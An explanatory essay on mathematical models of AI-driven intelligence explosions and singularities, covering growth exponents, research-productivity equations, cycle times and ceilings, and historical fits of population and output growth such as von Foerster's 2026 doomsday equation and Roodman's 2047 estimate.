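Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how much faster a better system improves. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast. Bostrom's three cases of recalcitrance correspond to p = 0, 1 and 2.

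### What the exponent does

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Every later doubling then takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it.

| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Level after 2 years | Level after 5 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 3.7 | 16 | Never |
| 1 | Equally long | 12 months | 4 | 32 | Never |
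| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 4.5 | 183 | Month 93 |
| 2 | Half as long | 17 hours | Infinite | – | Month 24 |

At p = 1.2, the doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 months and so on, and their total converges to about 93 months. The system passes a million times its starting level around month 87 and goes from there to infinity in the last six months. At p = 0.8, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After two years, the differences between the first three rows are still too small for most measures of AI capability to detect.

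In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found that any exponent p above 1 produces a mathematical singularity, and that a value closer to 1 only delays it. If the first doubling takes 12 months and p = 1.01, the singularity is about 145 years away, and for decades the curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential.

Growth doesn't have to follow the equation exactly for these conclusions to hold. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) show that if capability always grows at least as fast as kA^p with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the equation predicts. If it never grows faster than kA^p with p at or below 1 and k bounded, it cannot become infinite in finite time.

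Some economists have rejected models because they produce a singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a 2007 paper that counted a growth path for knowledge as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and was never zero at a finite date in the past. Applied to the equation above, these rules leave only p = 1. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't have to hold forever. Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities, which only show where the theory stops applying. This objection seems right, because at p = 1.2 a model that stopped applying in month 87 would already have predicted a millionfold rise.

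### How research produces the exponent

Most recent models get p from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (Ord, 2026) gives it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the time researchers lose to duplicated work and coordination. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62% instead of 100%. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find. At β = 0.9, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 46%.

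If the number of researchers stays constant, β rules out even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology progressed steadily because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing.

AI can supply the extra researchers itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does per unit of compute, and let C be the amount of compute. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

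dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of compute, this is the first equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses r for the exponent, but many other authors use it for the ratio.) The ratio is the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2, which leads to a singularity. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.78 and p is 0.8, and progress slows down. These values are illustrative, and the real ones have proved difficult to measure.

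In this model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent. But greater intelligence alone may not be enough to sustain exponential growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI labour, and finds that a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain such growth.

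The equation also leaves out money and other technologies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two more loops: progress in each field of research helps the other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas, so software research doesn't need to pass the threshold alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

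### Growing compute and a steady rate

In practice companies keep adding compute. Suppose it grows at a constant rate n, and call the growth rate of efficiency g. More compute pushes g up, while harder research pulls it down if λ is less than β. The two effects balance when

g = λn/(β − λ)

If λ is again 0.7 and β is 0.9, and compute doubles every year, efficiency settles at 3.5 doublings a year, or one every three and a half months. If the research workforce doubled every year without any help from better AI software, the steady rate would be λn/β, or one doubling every 15 months. The feedback makes progress permanently four and a half times as fast, even though r is below 1 and growth does not explode.

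Over time, g tends toward this steady rate. It falls when it is above the rate, because research gets harder faster than compute can compensate, and rises when it is below, because compute then more than compensates. Suppose an accident destroys half the compute, and the rest keeps doubling every year. Growth immediately drops to 62% of the steady rate, then recovers to 81% after two years and 95% after five. In the long run, the system is a year behind where it would have been.

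The system still depends on its supply of new compute. If n falls to zero, the steady growth rate is also zero, and progress keeps slowing. An observer might see growth rise for several years as AI takes over research, then settle into a fast, steady exponential, and could easily mistake the initial rise for self-sustaining acceleration.

If λ is greater than β, there is no such balance. Growth in compute and efficiency both raise g, and efficiency becomes infinite in finite time even if compute stays fixed. In the borderline case where λ equals β, growing compute makes g grow exponentially, so efficiency rises faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity. Which of these happens depends only on λ and β, not on where the system starts.

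All this assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. In the Jones equation, that means enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubts that λ stays the same. His example, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.

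To fix this, Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. The limit rises with what he calls parallelization technology, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, r above 1 still leads to the usual explosion. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the technological frontier, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. So r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, although r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are fixed.

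AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though that number would still be limited. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the group size beyond which additional agents only duplicate work.

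### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When dA/dt is a power of A, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this does not hold in general by letting the speed of progress be any function f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes time dA/f(A). If the times for all the steps from the starting level to infinity have a finite sum, the model has a singularity. Ord calls the requirement of a finite sum the blow-up condition. The function must also stay above zero throughout, or A stops rising.

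The function A log A grows faster than A but does not meet the blow-up condition. Suppose a system is one doubling above some base level and reaches two doublings after 12 months. Under this rule, the number of doublings doubles every year, so the system is at four after two years, eight after three and 1,024 after ten. Its level then has more than 300 digits, but it remains finite at every later date.

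Only a narrow range of functions produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Moravec found that multiplying A by the square of the logarithm instead, or by any other power of it above 1, brings the singularity back. If ideas getting harder to find had any substantial effect, growth would fall back to exponential or slower.

Growth could still fall in that range. Ord imagines a population of AI researchers in which each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the population, because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil made a similar argument about networks in 2003. The internet becomes more valuable to each user as the number of users grows, but less than proportionally, so he took its total value to be the number of users times the logarithm of that number. He also found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite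 knowledge. These are reasonable guesses about the form of the feedback, but Ord would treat this case as minor if improvement were really continuous.

### The time each cycle takes

AI companies improve their systems in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in steps, because the sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. If they are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, too short for most people to notice. A cycle of AI development can take months, so treating it as continuous may be misleading.

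Suppose that A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A² to it. Over the first five cycles, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it remains finite after any finite number of cycles. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in cycles, A reaches infinity exactly at the end of the first cycle.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, which is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with an idea from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. If digital researchers keep Moore's law going, each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's series of machines that are each twice as fast as their maker. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity again comes after four years.

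Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and proportionally faster as artificial ones join them. Society spends a constant amount each year on artificial scientists, and each dollar buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. If the first year's spending, at initial prices, could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community, the number of scientists becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because artificial scientists make computing cheaper, which lets the same budget buy more of them.

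Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold increase in scientific capacity was very likely within those 11 years. His assumption that each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research is more questionable, given Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's law.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) first assumes that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, and that faster computers produce knowledge faster. This model had a singularity, but Moravec called the assumption about computing speed "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. The model still had a singularity when he made computing power rise only with the square of knowledge, but not when he made it rise in proportion to knowledge.

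Ord proves that, when progress comes in steps, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the cycles continue. If cycle n takes 12/n months, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity no matter how much each cycle achieves. If cycle n takes 12/n^1.01 months, the total is finite, and a singularity occurs even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

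That second process shows how little a singularity can matter in practice. Capability becomes infinite after about a hundred years, but a year before that it has risen by only about 460 times the first cycle's gain, even though the number of cycles completed is 201 digits long. By contrast, a process that adds A² in each generation, with generations fixed at three months, has no singularity but grows more than three-millionfold in 15 months. Ord has shown that true singularities are hard to get, but that alone is weak evidence about how dangerous the growth would be.

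More importantly, real generation times probably cannot fall very far. Ord gives examples of feedback loops that take decades (a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips), months (better methods for training a model) and seconds (better software around an existing model). The fast loops change only a small part of the system, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. If the generation time has a minimum and each cycle multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles at a fast exponential rate. Ord thinks it might be reasonable to require companies to report their generation times.

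Doubling times cannot be used in place of generation times. In the example that adds A² each generation, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays constant.

### Singularities that come from the choice of scale

A curve can also reach infinity because of how people measure the system. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and engineers remove one of those ten each month. The number of mistakes falls steadily, but the average time between them rises from 10 hours at the start to 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. Fitting the equation dA/dt = kA^p to those times gives p = 2 and a singularity at ten months, although the system has only stopped making mistakes.

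Ord compares this with the singularity that appeared at the edge of a black hole in the first mathematical description of one. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates, not from the black hole itself. He classes METR's time horizon with the time between mistakes, which explains why the horizon could become infinite in an AI that still lacked creativity, for example. Even unlimited computational efficiency might not produce good results on tasks where nobody can score the answers reliably.

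Changing the scale can also make ordinary exponential growth appear or disappear. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so p is 1 on one scale and 0 on the other. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from benchmark results and say that the estimate does not depend on how the individual losses are rescaled, but this example shows that rescaling can change it. A singularity survives this change of scale, because if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord's blow-up condition gives the same result for both. The condition can give different results only when one measure has a maximum and the other does not, as with the error rate and the time between mistakes.

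### An explosion that ends by itself

The models so far keep the strength of the feedback constant. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets it change as AI improves. Mikhail Burtsev, a researcher at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. His version is:

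R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. When all three terms are constant and there is no delay, R equals the ratio r = λ/β in the Jones equation, with χa in place of λ and σ in place of β.

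Delay limits how fast an improvement can amplify itself. A small lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research takes place. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that is a factor of 2.25 a year. More spending can speed up progress without changing R, so the speed of progress is not good evidence of whether R is above or below 1.

Burtsev then supposes that each research paradigm, such as a particular kind of neural network, has a frontier it cannot pass. As AI approaches the frontier, σ rises without limit and R falls to zero, provided that χa stays bounded. Self-amplification must therefore end before the paradigm is exhausted.

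He simulated this with different values of a, placing human-level AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. The table shows how many years it takes to reach each.

| Feedback strength a | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

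At a = 0.5, R never reaches 1, but the feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. At a = 3, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before human-level AI, leaving the system with a lasting head start. Self-amplification lasts beyond superintelligence only at a = 15. The frontier is the same in every case, so the feedback changes how soon AI reaches it but not how capable AI can become.

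Nobody has measured a or the shape of the frontier. Burtsev chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour and took the 24 years from surveys of experts, so the dates are not forecasts. The qualitative result still holds for any paradigm with a frontier. A new paradigm can move the frontier outwards and push R back above 1, so there could be several bursts of self-amplification separated by slower periods.

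R can also be above 1 for a whole industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.6, and each gains as much from the other's improvements as from its own. Their combined R is 1.2. This is a mathematical version of the economy-wide growth that Hanson expected. A study of any single company could therefore miss an explosion.

### Ceilings and plateaus

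The standard equation for growth towards a limit is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Suppose K is a thousand times the starting level and capability initially doubles about once a year. After five years capability has risen 31-fold, compared with 32-fold for a pure exponential, so the ceiling is hard to detect. After ten years it has risen 506-fold, compared with 1,024-fold for the exponential, and after fifteen years 970-fold, compared with 32,768-fold.

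The plateau at K is an attractor in the strict sense. A rises when it is below K and falls when it is above, so it returns to K after any disturbance that doesn't reduce it to zero. Zero is also a resting point, but an unstable one, because any small increase from zero grows towards K. Explosive growth can also level off instead of heading to infinity, if a limiting term that is negligible at first eventually cancels f(A).

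Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, and growth that needs material resources must eventually slow to a similar pace. This limit is very distant. Physics also limits how much information fits into a given space, but that bound is high, at about 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram object with a radius of one metre.

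Ord expects other limits could come much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far less powerful than physics allows, and even the best neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of a chip. Training data may lack information that some skills require, especially knowledge that people seldom write down. Progress might also stop because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

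These limits have different consequences for the claim that an intelligence explosion has a natural endpoint. A ceiling set by the laws of physics is the same for every project with the same resources. A weakness in the original AI, or in its paradigm, would stop one project while another could continue, so there would be several plateaus, and a project's starting point would determine which one it reached. If f(A) falls to zero at any level, a system that starts below that level cannot improve past it without some outside change, even if progress beyond it would be easy.

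Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability to describe an explosion in phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles become shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches the ceiling and levels off.

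Suppose each cycle improves AI by 10%, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum cycle length, capability would become infinite after ten years. If no cycle can take less than a week, the system follows the same path until about two months before the ten-year mark, when it is 37 times its starting level. From then on it grows 142-fold a year. It would take about two more years to reach a ceiling of a million times the starting level, plus some time for the final slowdown. People living through this would see an enormous acceleration, but the minimum cycle length would rule out a singularity from the start.

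The models therefore give more support to growth that tends toward a high plateau than to endless growth, provided that progress doesn't stall on the way up. They don't show that AI would reach this plateau quickly. With r below 1 and a fixed supply of compute, a system could take centuries to approach it.

### Why a few years of data cannot settle the outcome

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but observers only see a finite part of that range. If a system has p = 1.2 during its first thousandfold rise and p = 0.8 ever after, there is no singularity, whereas there is one if the two values are reversed. Extrapolating from measurements of the first thousandfold rise, however precise, would give the wrong answer in both cases. Likewise, observing generation times get shorter for a decade can't establish whether there is a minimum.

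Ord gives an example of how easily people could misread an acceleration. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under dA/dt = kA^p, such growth has to end in a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and always stays finite.

He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. It would also help to know whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how short a training run or an experiment could become. Near the threshold, even good measurements would not help much, because growth with p = 0.99 and p = 1.01 looks almost the same for decades. The next few doublings are easier to predict from a measured exponent, because the prediction doesn't require knowing how the curve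 ends, as long as whatever produced the recent growth keeps operating.

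## Long historical series: population, output and the cost of new ideas

For much of history, world population grew at a rising percentage rate, apparently because more people produced more ideas, and better technology fed more people, who then produced more ideas. Several researchers have modelled this loop with versions of the equation dA/dt = kA^p, and the best-known fit has a mathematical singularity on 13 November 2026.

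### The doomsday equation

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that had this date as its title. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They wrote this as

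dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

where N is the number of people and a is a constant, and fitted it to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the growth exponent p almost exactly 2. The solution is

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and population becomes infinite. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years.

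Von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), and he chose the day because it was his birthday. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern reads the paper as a case for deliberately lowering the birth rate, since human ingenuity would keep famine and disease from limiting population growth.

The table compares the equation's values with the actual figures, which come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and, for 2023, from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

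| Year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth over the next decade, by the equation | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | – | – |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.06 | – | – |

Population exceeded the equation's predictions for about thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and population only fell below its predictions from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, though the equation required it to keep rising. Population was so far above the predicted total by then that, even with slower growth, the prediction took decades to overtake it.

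This helps explain why researchers date the failure so differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates population's departure from the curve to within a few years of 1960, while Yakovenko dates it to after 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010), which used a curve with a later singularity, still found no clear deviation fifty years after von Foerster's paper. The growth rate is therefore a better indicator of the end of an acceleration than the level, which can stay close to the earlier curve for a generation.

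The equation was bound to fail close to its own singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives it as an approximation to a fuller growth law, valid only while population is small enough. But population departed from the equation much earlier, because people had fewer children, not because food or space ran short. MacEachern notes that the global birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level. The equation depended only on the number of people, so it could not account for rising incomes, better contraception or the fall in child deaths. It is the clearest case of a super-exponential fit that failed because something outside the equation changed.

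The good fit before 1960 may also have been partly luck. Von Foerster and his students calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko finds that the curve fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population followed a slower curve that pointed to a singularity in 3130. Growth sped up roughly fourfold around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, a forecaster in 1690 who fitted the earlier data perfectly would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

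Yakovenko's own replacement curve has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. It may already be in trouble, since *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, a Slovenian news report on the doomsday date, gives the current figure as about 8.3 billion. (He used a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the United Nations one.)

### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the loop. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per person falls back to the level where births just replace deaths. Population can then grow only as fast as technology allows, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size,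 which again gives p = 2.

He tested this on estimates going back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BCE to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by 2% a year. Across 37 periods, population size strongly predicted the population growth rate.

The relationship is much less regular over shorter periods. In Kremer's own table, population tripled from 50 to 150 million between 1000 BCE and 200 BCE, or 0.14% a year. Between the years 1 and 1000 it rose from 170 to 265 million, or 0.04% a year. The model predicts growth more than twice as fast in the second period as in the first, but population grew a third as fast. Kremer argues that the effects of wars, plagues and bad institutions average out over long enough periods. They may, but a few thousand years of data contain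 few periods of that length.

His second test avoids some of this. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been technologically ahead when Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
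| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 |

The regions' technology follows the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities and farming, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools, and the Tasmanians had neither of those tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. That calculation assumes that nothing else about the regions mattered, but they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate. The comparison is still better evidence than the long series that larger populations produce more ideas, because it does not depend on knowing exactly how many people lived in 3000 BCE.

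Kremer also had an explanation for the slowdown. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person starts to rise. At high incomes, people have fewer children. His model can therefore produce thousands of years of acceleration followed by a levelling-off. But he was writing in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible.

### Roodman's 2047, and the data behind it

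Economic output might be a better measure than population, since machines can do some of the work that extra people used to do. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a curve to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman's model adds random shocks to the usual equation, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by a thousand years. His preferred estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the 2019 level, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens.

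Roodman calls the result implausible, and his margin of error assumes the model is correct. Adding older data and using annual figures after 1950 moves the date to 2060. Fitting the model to population alone puts it in 2175.

The predicted date of the explosion also moves later as data are added. Roodman's median year was 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019. Since 1960, growth has fallen steadily further below the model's predictions. The model does even worse on output per person, the closest of these measures to technology, where the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

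Roodman has a good theoretical reason for not dropping the idea altogether. Standard economic models produce steady growth only if they assume that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then drops to zero. So he reads the infinities mainly as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. Growth of 2% a year might not be an attractor, in the sense used earlier.

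That reading is easier to defend than the date, but US growth poses a problem for it. US income per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year, even though population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. Roodman admits that no simple theory explains this. The steadiness could be a two-century pause in a longer acceleration, or it could be how rich economies behave.

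The early data are too poor to settle the question. Kremer relied mostly on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. *We do not know the Population of Every Country in the World* describes many of the atlas's figures as "little more than guesses", and adds that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. Kremer's three oldest figures come from an article by Edward Deevey that cites no sources, as Hanson (2000) points out. Early output is even harder to estimate. In *Estimating World GDP*, DeLong (1998) produced one version of a million-year series by assuming that income per person before 1820 followed population growth. That version of output is therefore not independent of the population data, and fitting a curve to both is closer to one test than two.

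Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* set off a long argument about whether such data can support a smooth acceleration, or whether a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry, would fit as well. Roodman replied in the comments that critics were too concerned with whether p is exactly 2, as in Kremer's model, because any p above 1 gives a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but one equation may not hold throughout history. If it does, the size of the economy is itself a reason to expect another acceleration. If growth came in jumps, each had its own cause, and the case for AI as the next one has to rest on what AI can do. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the idea of a loop between people and ideas, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)", which seems about right.

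### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay, and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that evolution and technology both speed up because each stage provides the tools for the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns. In his account, any one technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one levels off. His best evidence is the amount of computation a dollar buys, which kept rising across five kinds of machine, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

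His most famous chart shows milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, language, writing and the computer. It plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that leads to the present.

Critics objected that the choice of milestones produces the line. Suppose someone listing the most important events of the last million years favours recent ones because they are more familiar, and picks one event each from about 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the chart shows a perfect acceleration towards today. A scholar in 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. Kurzweil replied with fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural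 History, which all gave a similar pattern. This rules out the idea that he picked the events to suit his argument, but it does not answer the main objection, because people living in the same period compiled all the lists and could share the same bias.

Someone can trust the milestones without accepting his conclusion. Andrey Korotayev, who studies mathematical patterns in history, agrees that very simple curves describe them surprisingly well, but he thinks the date at which the curve becomes infinite is more likely to be an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows. World population followed this pattern. The computing curve is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements of actual machines, but it doesn't show how much effort the progress took.

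### The rising cost of ideas

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research effort growth requires in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers would keep growth constant. They also looked at single products, since research productivity in the whole economy could appear to fall only because researchers are spread over more products.

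| What was improving | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| US soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Cancer research showed the same decline. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with a gain of more than eight years of life per 100,000 people. By 2006, the gain was just over one year. For the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Growth stayed roughly steady only because the country kept adding researchers.

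Research gets harder at very different rates in different fields, so these numbers do not prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible, as many people believe they do. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. For the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity needs between eight and nine times as many researchers as the last. In the Jones equation, these figures correspond to a β of about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy. If researchers lose no time to duplicated work, the returns to research, r, are about 5 for chips and a third for the economy. If AI did all the research and the supply of other inputs stayed fixed, the value for chips would give self-sustaining acceleration, but the value for the economy would not.

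Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure, because a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. The comparison still shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" is compatible with either outcome.

Roodman similarly argues that research productivity can fall for centuries while growth keeps accelerating, provided that higher output also leads to more people and more machines. Their growth can make up for the worsening returns on research. In the past, this worked for as long as higher output led to more people.

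### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus searched ordinary economic statistics for signs of a coming acceleration in growth. He asked what would happen as computing became ever cheaper. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, businesses increasingly replace labour with computers and software, nearly all income goes to capital, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, cheap computing makes up a shrinking share of the economy, and the inputs that remain scarce limit growth.

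If a singularity were approaching, economic data should show signs of it long before it arrived. Productivity growth should be rising, capital should be taking a larger share of income, and information technology should account for a growing share of business investment and consumer spending. Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind on US data, and five were negative. Productivity growth, for example, was not rising. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in total capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

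His data end before companies began using large language models, so they do not capture the effects of those models. The tests are still worth repeating because they cover causes as well as totals. But they would probably give little warning of an explosion that began inside a few AI companies, because AI could improve very quickly for a year or two before the rest of the economy had bought enough of it to change the national accounts.

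### Repairing the broken link

Historical growth accelerated through a loop in which people produced ideas, ideas raised output, and output supported more people. The first two steps still work, although new ideas take more effort to find than they used to. The third broke down when families began having fewer children as they grew richer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes that year as the one when the singularity was "cancelled", and suggests that AI could bring it back by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more could buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher on them, regardless of the birth rate.

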